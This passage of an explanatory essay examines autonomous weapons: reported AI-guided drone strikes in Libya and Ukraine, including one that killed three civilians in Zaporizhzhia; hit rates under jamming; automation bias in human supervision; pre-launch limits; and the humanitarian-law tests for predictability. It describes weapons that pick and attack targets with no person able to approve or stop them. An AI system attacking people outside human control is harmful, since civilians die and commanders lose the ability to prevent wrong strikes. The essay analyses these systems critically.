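The oldest case comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that in 2020 forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones to hunt down retreating troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter whose maker advertises machine learning for recognising targets, and called it a lethal autonomous weapon. It said such weapons could attack without a data link, a capability it described as "fire, forget and find". But it did not describe a particular autonomous attack or say that anyone had died in one, and the manufacturer's chief executive said the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше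 знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, treats the episode as a possible autonomous use with no confirmed death. The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, but it provides only weak evidence of what the drone's software did there.

The second report appeared on 10 June 2026 and concerns a test that Ukrainian forces reportedly carried out in about mid-2024, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at an event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Glavcom, ten quadcopters with onboard AI flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they searched an assigned stretch of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised. Nobody could see their video or stop them. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous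 Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead".

That is a confident prediction of effects, but it holds only if everyone in the area is a Russian soldier. The same drones would kill civilians or Ukrainian soldiers if they were used over a village or a stretch of front where Ukrainian soldiers had advanced that morning. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* lists friendly fire and strikes on civilian objects among the reasons such tests remain exceptional.

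The result is also hard to interpret. Observers using piloted drones later saw several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives the number of dead as two. No account explains what happened to each of the ten drones, how many attacked anything, or how the observers distinguished the drones' victims from those of other weapons on a heavily contested part of the front. If a drone had mistaken a tree stump for a target or flown into a ditch, there would be no recording of it. The sources also disagree about whose drones they were. AVBrief calls them Kokhanovskyy's own, while RBC-Ukraine says that Aero Center had no connection with the test.

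Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls confirmation unlikely because Ukraine officially forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

The third case has more evidence. On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone that killed them was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for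 contacting an operator. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside, which are small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the modules in Russia but resellers do.

The software is stronger evidence than the missing antenna that the drone chose its target, because a drone that simply flies to a stored position doesn't need an antenna either. One module had no encryption, so investigators could see stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to hold its course, and code that they say showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. Such a list shows what the developers wanted the drone to find, but not what else the trained network would classify as a match.

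Times reporters saw and photographed modules in two drones that had failed to explode, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The investigators' account of that drone and all the analysis of its code come from one side in the war. This evidence is still considerably better than what exists for Libya or Bakhmut. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

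The description "fully autonomous", used in most headlines, needs some care. Investigators believe that a person programmed the drones to fly to that petrol station, where the software was to pick the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank. Whether a person or the software chose the target therefore depends on whether the target was the station or the tank. The Ukrainian system that lets a pilot mark a rough location and then finds the car works similarly, but here nobody was watching or could call off the attack.

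It is also unclear whether the recogniser failed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a building near its target, a propane tank at a petrol station, and exploded there. On that account, the three people died because of a navigation error, and a drone that worked perfectly would have hit the tank, which could easily have killed more. The public also doesn't know what the operators intended, so this may have been an unintended engagement or a deliberate attack on civilians that went slightly wrong. Even without understanding the software, the operators could foresee an explosion at or near a place full of civilians.

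### Hit rates under jamming

Published figures on how often AI-guided drones hit their targets in combat seem to be rough estimates rather than measurements. Anduril says that early in the war jamming left many drones in Ukraine with hit rates of 10 to 15%. In a 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare, Bondar estimated that onboard guidance raises the hit rate from 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. At those rates, a unit needs an average of five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than 1.5 with it.

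An improvement of that size is plausible, because it does not require a very good recogniser. Suppose that jamming cuts the link during the last 500 metres on three flights out of four, and that pilots hit on 60% of the flights where the link holds. The overall hit rate is 15%. Now let the on-board computer fly the last 500 metres and hit 75% of the time, link or no link. The rate rises fivefold, to 75%, although the computer is only modestly better than a pilot with a clear picture. If the enemy stopped jamming, the gain would shrink to the difference between 60% and 75%. (These numbers are invented, apart from the distance.)

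The case for onboard guidance under jamming is strong in principle, and manufacturers and soldiers who keep buying it presumably see some benefit, but not every drone sold as autonomous gets that benefit. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius in 2024 because it often lost communications and could not strike its targets, according to RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drones also had trouble, and a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Such problems can keep a drone from getting near a target, however good its recogniser is. However, Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian Navy has been satisfied with a more recent delivery of advanced Altius drones.

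The official Ukrainian figures don't show how much AI guidance helps. Successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026, but this could be because the drones got better or because units flew more of them. For example, if hits rose from 1,000 in 2,000 flights to 10,000 in 20,000 flights, the hit rate would have stayed at 50%, and if the 10,000 hits took 50,000 flights, it would have fallen to 20%. The ministry's trial of hands-off drones doesn't show the size of the benefit either, because it had no comparison group of ordinary drones flying under the same jamming.

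Comparisons from the front can also mislead because commanders may give the expensive guided drones to their best pilots, or save them for vehicles in the open, where the software works best. Either choice would raise the hit rate even if the guidance contributed nothing. A fair comparison would assign guided and unguided drones at random to the same crews, on the same days, against the same kinds of target, and count every launch. Ukraine's army flies enough drones to arrange this quite easily, and may already have done so in secret.

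An 80% hit rate, even if accurate, would show only how often drones reach the object they locked onto. That measures guidance when a pilot chose the object, but when software chose it, evaluators also need to know what share of the hits were on things the operators meant to attack. No one has published that figure for any weapon in Ukraine.

### What is missing from the record

Much of the missing information exists but is not public. Ukraine's armed forces declined to discuss Anduril's equipment with Reuters because information about the effectiveness of weapons is secret by law. This secrecy hides the drones' weaknesses from Russian units, but also from allied armies that might buy the drones.

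Some evidence of how these weapons perform may not exist. A drone that attacks without a link sends back no video and leaves no operator's log, and if it works as intended, it destroys its own computer. Small Wars Journal points out that this makes violations of the law harder to verify and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, the reporters could inspect drones that had failed to detonate. A type that always exploded would leave much less to examine, and its strikes might be attributed to ordinary piloted drones. Outsiders are therefore most likely to learn about autonomy from weapons that malfunction or from tests that someone wants to publicize.

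Nearly everyone who talks publicly about these weapons has a reason to. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, and so does Anduril, which says that competitors fed the stories about its failures to the press. Reporters look for crashes more than for uneventful flights. Ukraine has a strong reason to publicise Russian drones that kill civilians, and much less reason to publicise any mistakes by its own drones. The reports may still be true, but the number of known cases can't be used as an estimate of how many occurred.

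Attacks that people planned with the help of software should not count as evidence of how autonomous weapons behave. American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of a campaign in early 2026, and Homeland Security Newswire credits AI-assisted systems with part of that speed. If such a system recommended the wrong building and an officer approved it, the failure would be serious, but an army would learn little from it about what a drone does when nobody approves its attack.

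Nobody outside the armed forces can say whether autonomous weapons attack the wrong target more or less often than piloted ones, or whether the learned components are to blame when they do. The small number of known cases doesn't show that these weapons are safe, because wrong attacks that nobody witnessed would be missing from the public record. The Patriot accidents are much better understood because the victims were on the same side as the battery. Britain and the United States had to account for the dead airmen, could question the surviving crews, and knew roughly how many aircraft had passed safely. For the strike in Zaporizhzhia, the people who could say how many drones Russia launched and what it expected them to hit are in Russia.

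## Can human supervision and built-in limits make effects predictable?

An army that can't foresee all of a weapon's errors can still limit the harm they cause. It can keep a person in a position to prevent an attack, restrict what the weapon may attack and where and when, or add software that stops it from firing when something appears wrong. These measures usually also prevent some attacks on valid targets.

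### Approving an attack and stopping one

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must approve each attack, so nothing happens if they look away. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may sit at a similar screen but only watches, so the attack goes ahead even if they aren't paying attention.

Human approval can greatly increase the share of attacks that are aimed at real targets. In an earlier example, the recogniser searched 1,000 objects and accepted about five real targets and ten other objects, so 32% of what it accepted were targets. If an operator approves 95% of the real targets and refuses 90% of the other objects, targets make up 82% of the attacks. If the operator trusts the software too much and refuses only 40% of the other objects, the share falls to 43%, which is not much better than the 32% without an operator.

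*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists three things a human supervisor needs to stop a weapon: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working way to intervene. It adds that supervision is "not a panacea" even when all three are present.

Scharre retells an incident from the 1999 Kosovo war that shows human supervision at its best. An American F-15E crew launched a guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it using the camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Afterwards, the crew found a church on the recording but no identifiable radar.

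The officer was watching one weapon and had nine seconds. Someone who supervised 20 weapons and looked at each screen in turn for three seconds would return to each screen once a minute. They would have a 15% chance of starting a look at the right screen within a particular nine seconds.

Supervisors can also limit the harm after a first mistake. Scharre argues that people kept the Patriot accidents of 2003 from turning into mass shootdowns, because crews regained control after each one. But regaining control did not remove the causes. The day after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, another battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery and destroyed its radar. Nine days later, a Patriot killed Lieutenant White.

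### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report in June. The doctrine says that a human currently initiates actions, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible whatever tools they use.

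A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

Both statements can be true because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. However, a commander could be "in charge" of a weapon that waits for approval or of one that attacks unless someone stops it. American forces have also long had air-defence systems that can fire without waiting for approval, as the Patriot battery that killed White did. Perhaps the official left these out because they follow written rules and so might not count as AI.

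Critics doubt that control is guaranteed either by requiring human approval or by having a person monitor the weapon and stop it if necessary. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that monitoring by a person who can stop the weapon "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because short decision times and trust in the machine turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

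### Do people catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

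| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot's advice contradicted people's answers half the time, and people almost never changed an answer when the advice matched it. Over all trials, accuracy therefore fell to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online, the latter little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The robot's advice contained no information about the correct answers, but it removed most of the online participants' advantage over chance.

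The task was deliberately hard, and nobody told the participants whether they or the robot had been right, so they had little chance to learn that its advice was worthless. The participants were also not soldiers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The bias was absent or much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work.

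*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an experiment closer to a military setting. In it, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. A human or AI adviser then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for 702 university-educated people of similar age from the nine-country survey used in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). (A table in the West Point study gives 14% and 23%, a similar ratio.) The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

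Training or skill may explain the difference. The cadets got 77% right in the practice rounds and the others got 52%, so the cadets had better reason to keep their first answers. The two groups also took the test three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the result shows training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

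Soldiers can also trust a machine too little. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. It found strong aversion to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, no participant who had a robot adviser reported following it blindly, although people may not notice or admit that they do. Distrust can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

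These results suggest that rubber-stamping is a danger but not a certainty. An army that adds a supervisor also has to predict the supervisor's behaviour, which varies with training, the stakes and the design of the screen. Better software may make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If a recogniser is wrong once in 1,000 requests, its operator will usually have approved hundreds of good attacks before a bad one appears.

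Small design choices can help people supervise these weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Refusing an attack should therefore take no more work than approving it. Armies can also include deliberately wrong attack requests in training, so that crews get used to refusing.

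Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it rather than from the technology itself. This argument fits a system whose advice someone reads before each strike, but it fits less well when a drone is out of contact, because no operator is involved who could over-rely on it.

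### When the link fails

A remote supervisor needs a radio link, and an enemy will try to cut it. Scharre describes three ways to program an uncrewed vehicle for losing the link. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that a person approved earlier. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets that it finds itself.

Whether a drone is fail-safe or fail-deadly determines what an enemy gains by jamming it. Jamming prevents fail-safe drones from starting any new attacks, but fail-deadly drones continue attacking without supervision. If jamming cuts the link on three flights in four, a fail-deadly weapon is unsupervised most of the time, whatever its official classification. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for contacting an operator, so this choice didn't arise.

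Scharre points out that the people supervising autonomous weapons in 2016 were on the same ship, vehicle or base as the weapon. They had wired connections to it and could physically switch it off. A distant supervisor can act only through software, and a hacker might cause wrong attacks and block the command to stop them.

### Limits on targets, area, time and attacks

Limits set before launch work even without a communications link to an operator. The ICRC says that restricting a weapon's task, surroundings, operating time and area can make the consequences of using it more predictable, though some unpredictability always remains. Each limit affects a different aspect of the damage a weapon could do.

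| Limit | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Objects the weapon could mistake for targets, and the harm from a mistake | Every other kind of target |
| Area | Objects the weapon meets | Targets that are elsewhere or move away |
| Duration | Objects met, and time for the scene to change | The ability to wait for a hidden target |
| Number of attacks | The most wrong attacks one weapon can make | More flights for the same result |
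| Self-deactivation | Harm after the mission ends or control is lost | Some weapons that could still have been useful |

Limiting the area a munition searches reduces the chance of a false attack. By Jacques's formula, at 0.01 false attacks per square kilometre, a munition that searches 50 square kilometres has a 39% chance of making a false attack. If the army cuts the area to 5 square kilometres, the chance falls to 5%. But if the enemy vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere in the original 50, the smaller area has only a 10% chance of containing it. The army therefore needs to know roughly where the target is before it can shrink the area without greatly reducing the chance of finding it.

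A limit on flight time reduces the chance that the scene changes after launch. Suppose civilians have a 10% chance per hour of arriving on an empty road. The chance that they arrive during a flight is under 3% if it lasts 15 minutes and 23% if it lasts two and a half hours. But a radar crew that knows about a 15-minute limit can switch off its radar and wait for the time to run out.

A cap on the number of attacks is simple, but it applies to each weapon separately. If 100 drones share a fault and each may attack once, they can make 100 wrong attacks. Scharre therefore advises armies to consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together. A commander could send ten drones first, check what they hit and then send the rest. This would limit the first round of errors to ten, but the commander would lose the advantage of surprise, and ten drones are easier to shoot down than 100.

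Self-deactivation prevents a lost weapon from becoming a lasting danger like an old mine. It does not prevent mistakes before the weapon deactivates, and the mechanism can fail. If 1% of 10,000 weapons fail to deactivate, 100 remain dangerous.

A clock can enforce a time limit, and a counter can enforce a cap on attacks, even if the recogniser misidentifies every object. But a rule to attack only tanks relies on the same recogniser that may mistake a hay baler for a tank. Limits on target type work better when the target has a signature that few other things share, such as an air-defence radar's signal, or when the rule covers fewer kinds of object. A narrower rule might well have prevented a Patriot battery from shooting down a Tornado jet in 2003.

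Armies could also exclude people as targets. Scharre thought in 2016 that this would put them at little disadvantage, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for a person to approve each shot, and because jamming would matter mainly in attacks on equipment such as radars and aircraft. The second reason now looks dated, because jamming in Ukraine affects small drones all along the front, and the reported test near Bakhmut sent drones to kill soldiers.

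### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector that compares each new picture with the training pictures and holds fire if the new one looks too different. One common method compares numbers that the recogniser computes internally for each picture. Suppose it used only one such number, and the training pictures averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A new picture that scored 60 would be four standard deviations away, so a detector with a threshold of three would flag it.

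The earlier example of an army that tested its weapon only in familiar conditions shows what this could achieve. In the war, 5% of encounters were unfamiliar and a fifth of those went wrong, which is 1% of all encounters. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the unfamiliar encounters but also flags 5% of the familiar ones and, for simplicity, that all familiar encounters go right.

| Out of 10,000 encounters | Total | Withheld | Go ahead |
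|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 475 | 9,025 |
| Unfamiliar, would go right | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Unfamiliar, would go wrong | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The detector reduces errors from 1% to 0.1% of encounters. However, it also withholds action in nearly 5% of encounters because it mistakes ordinary scenes for unfamiliar ones, and in another 3.6% that were unfamiliar but would have gone right. Only 90 of its 925 flags prevent an error, so a crew that reviews them will find about nine in ten unnecessary and may start to override them by habit.

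An army also has the least reason to trust the 90% figure, because testers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar scenes they have thought of.

The detector may also fail when the recogniser does, because it uses the recogniser's internal numbers. If a hay baler produces almost the same numbers as a tank, the recogniser classifies it as a tank and the detector classifies it as familiar. If this happens with half of the 100 errors, 50 remain instead of ten. A separate measure, such as contrast, avoids this problem but may miss important differences, since smoke and dust that look equally hazy can affect a recogniser very differently.

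A detector that blocks attacks when inputs look unfamiliar can also flag too much when the weapon is moved or conditions change. After the first snowfall, for example, it might flag nearly everything, which would make the weapon safe but useless. The crew would then have a strong reason to raise the threshold for flagging, without knowing how many errors this would let through.

### Abstention, second opinions and explanations

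A weapon can also hold fire when its recogniser's confidence score is low. This helps with ambiguous images, such as a vehicle half hidden by trees, but does little to prevent confident mistakes like those of the US Air Force's experimental missile-finding program.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested ways to divide decisions between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and passed uncertain cases to people, together with its prediction. People made less effort when the AI was confident, so asking them to confirm those cases may add less safety than it appears to. The policy depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy, and in new conditions it often doesn't. An armed drone without a communications link also can't pass uncertain cases to a person, so it has to let some real targets go.

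Designers can require two different recognisers to agree that an object is a target. If each accepts 95% of targets and 1% of other objects, and their errors are independent, together they accept 90% of targets and 0.01% of other objects. In the search among 1,000 objects, this raises the share of accepted objects that are targets from 32% to about 98%. But different networks tend to make mistakes on the same pictures. If the second recogniser repeats 30% of the first one's false identifications, the share is only about 60%.

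Different sensors probably help more than different networks. A painted decoy that fools two cameras may not give off heat like an engine, and an infrared sensor could detect the difference. But extra sensors add weight and cost, which matters for a $500 drone. Requiring the sensors to agree before an attack also makes it easier for an enemy to prevent one, since fooling a single sensor is enough.

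Explanation methods are meant to show why a network gave its answer. A simple one covers part of a picture, runs the network again and records how far the score for that answer falls. Repeating this across the picture produces a map of the areas that affected the answer. With the radar images of military vehicles, such a map could show testers that a network was relying on the ground around the vehicle. Engineers could then fix the training data before anyone used the weapon.

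Explanations are less reliable during an attack. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations made the Israeli participants less averse to the algorithm and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. But being more willing to use advice is an improvement only if people can still tell when the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, add that object detectors often become less explainable when the data change. An operator may therefore get the worst explanations when the detector is most likely to be wrong.

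### Combining people and machines

Scharre concludes that armies should combine people and machines wherever they can. He distinguishes three jobs a person may do in an attack. The essential operator makes the weapon work, the moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, and the fail-safe intervenes when something goes wrong. The officer over Kosovo did all three. Software can take over much of the operator's job and may do it better, but Scharre thinks the other two are far harder to automate.

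C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, combines human supervision with built-in limits. Its radars track incoming rounds, and its software marks areas around friendly aircraft where the gun must not fire. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before pressing a button to authorise the shot. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, while the operator can react to something the system's designers didn't foresee. Because each shot needs approval, one error does not automatically lead to many.

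Scharre also cites chess, where teams of people and computers used to beat either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. Scharre anticipated this in a footnote, which says that a person already added no value when players had only 30 to 60 seconds per move. He compares that situation to defence against a mass missile attack. But chess is a poor guide to the moral agent's job, because a chess program has complete information about the position, while a drone can't detect that two governments agreed a ceasefire an hour ago.

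A serious objection to relying on human supervision is that armies want autonomy most when a person can't approve or stop the weapon's attacks, because the enemy is jamming their radios or attacking too fast for people to respond.

The speed of an engagement is less of a problem in defence. Missiles flying towards a ship are unlike most other things in the sky, the ship's gun has a short range, and its crew can switch it off. Tight limits can therefore replace much of the supervision that a person has no time to provide, as long as few friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

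Jamming doesn't always stop a person from choosing the target. The pilot of the Lupynis drone chooses it before the last 500 metres, so losing the link after that doesn't change what the drone attacks. Scharre suggests keeping controllers in nearby vehicles, which could use short-range radio links that are harder to jam. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect.

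The objection is strongest against a weapon sent to find new targets far out of communications range. Scharre accepts that full autonomy might be useful there, but doubts that armies need it for attacks. If they use it anyway, they have to rely on limits set before launch, which work best in a small area, for a short time and against a known kind of target. But commanders usually want such a weapon because the target could be anywhere, which makes it hard to keep the area small.

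## How predictable must a weapon be to be lawful?

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, does not require weapons to be predictable or set a maximum error rate. But several of its rules require a person to judge an attack before it happens, and nobody can do that without some idea of what the weapon will hit. Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the treaty but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

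A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must make these judgements early. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that each strike is a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the commander must assess every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC compares this to the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, and on whether a weapon's whole flight might count as one attack.

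### Distinction

Armies may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always meets both conditions, but a civilian bus meets them only while the enemy is using it, for instance to carry soldiers. So the commander has to predict which objects the recogniser will identify as targets and whether they will be military objectives when the weapon strikes. Even a recogniser that identified buses perfectly wouldn't establish their legal status. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

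People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded becomes protected from attack within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. States also disagree on what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France regard it as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate.

The law also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what, besides enemy military vehicles, could trigger a strike. This rule is more workable if it requires the commander to know what kinds of object are in the area and to have evidence of how the weapon's learned recogniser treats them. An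 army could meet that standard at sea or in a valley it has surveyed, but hardly in a city. If the rule instead required a complete list of possible triggers, no army could lawfully use a learned recogniser except in an empty area, because nobody can list everything that would fool a trained network.

### A proportionality judgement for a whole district

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander judges this beforehand, so an attack that turns out worse than anyone could reasonably have foreseen doesn't break the rule. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that, in Germany's view, "no abstract calculations" of military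 advantage are possible.

The following numbers are therefore only an illustration. A commander knows of ten enemy tanks in a district. A strike on any of the eight in open fields would probably kill no civilians. A strike on the tank beside a farmhouse would kill one on average, and a strike on the tank in a village street would kill nine. A loitering munition will attack the first tank it finds, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. The expected number of civilian deaths is

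0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1

Suppose one expected death would be acceptable for a tank in this battle, but nine would be excessive. The launch is lawful if the commander may use the average, but unlawful if, as the ICRC argues, every possible strike has to be lawful.

The ICRC's position seems right here, because the commander knows which tank endangers civilians. Removing the village from the search area reduces the expected deaths from 1 to 0.11 and gives up only one target in ten. Averages also don't show how the risk of hitting a village grows when an army repeats the attack. If it launches one such munition in each of ten similar districts, there is a 65% chance that at least one hits a tank in a village.

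The judgement is harder if the commander knows only that about one tank in ten is likely to be among houses. The commander then has no single place to exclude, and has to keep the munition away from every built-up area or have a person approve the strike. The military advantage is uncertain too. If the enemy has abandoned three of the ten tanks, the munition destroys only 0.7 working tanks on average, so the expected deaths per working tank destroyed rise from 1 to 1.4. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as the village losing its water supply if the explosion beside the farmhouse would destroy the pump.

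### Precautions in attack

Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. So they need to predict how an autonomous weapon would compare with the alternatives, and whether anyone will be able to stop it.

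Sullivan argues that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to it. This is a serious problem when an officer approves targets proposed by software. When a drone is out of radio contact, nobody verifies the individual target, and the commander has to rely on having checked the area beforehand. The word "feasible" might excuse a commander who couldn't recall a drone because the enemy had jammed it. It is a weaker excuse if the commander expected jamming and had a missile that could have hit the same target at a known position.

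### Weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The reviewer judges a type of weapon rather than a single attack. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers normally consider only the intended circumstances of use. Commanders may then assume that the weapon is lawful within the limits the review sets. If the reviewer misjudges how a recogniser behaves in snow, every commander who uses it in winter may rely on that mistake.

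Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform incorrectly, and to test for all of them. Holland Michel's argument about known unknowns implies that no such list can exist for a learned component. A reviewer can still limit approval to conditions like those in the weapon's tests, such as summer grassland with no civilian vehicles nearby, and require a new review before anyone uses the weapon in other conditions.

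A network that keeps changing makes reviews harder. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's expert group on these weapons, would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. If developers retrain a recogniser every three weeks, a state could have to review it 17 times a year.

Article 36 also gives no method or standard of proof, and states review their own weapons, usually in secret. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue that Article 36 contains so little detail that they doubt it is currently suitable for checking whether autonomous weapons comply with the law.

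### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". One rule would cover weapons whose design prevents such understanding. Another would cover particular uses, and would require the user to understand enough to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC considered bans essential for only two categories of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people.

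It is difficult to say what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. In 2019 the ICRC itself wrote that all autonomous weapons will be unpredictable to some degree, because their surroundings trigger them. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum, so there is no obvious line between the weapons a treaty should ban and the rest.

Some cases are fairly clear. The ICRC thinks a weapon that changes its own model after activation, so that it attacks in circumstances its user didn't foresee, would probably be indiscriminate by nature. It has similar doubts about complex swarms. A Harpy searching for air-defence radars in an empty desert, however, would presumably be lawful.

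A drone that uses a frozen recogniser to look for tanks is in between, and whether the ban would cover it depends partly on the word "explained". The commander of the weapon that always fails in fog can predict its failures very well without being able to explain them. If a weapon must be explainable as well as predictable, the ban could cover almost every learned recogniser, since Wood and Rebera think that virtually all of them are opaque even to their developers. The proposal refers to a weapon's effects, which suggests a more lenient reading, in which it is enough to explain that the drone will hit armoured vehicles in this valley and why nothing else there resembles one. But elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC writes that nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose "output" they can't understand, predict or explain.

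There is good reason to want explanations of a system's answers too. Boothby asks whether success in tests is enough if a system might be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, as the networks did when they recognised the ground in radar images instead of the vehicles.

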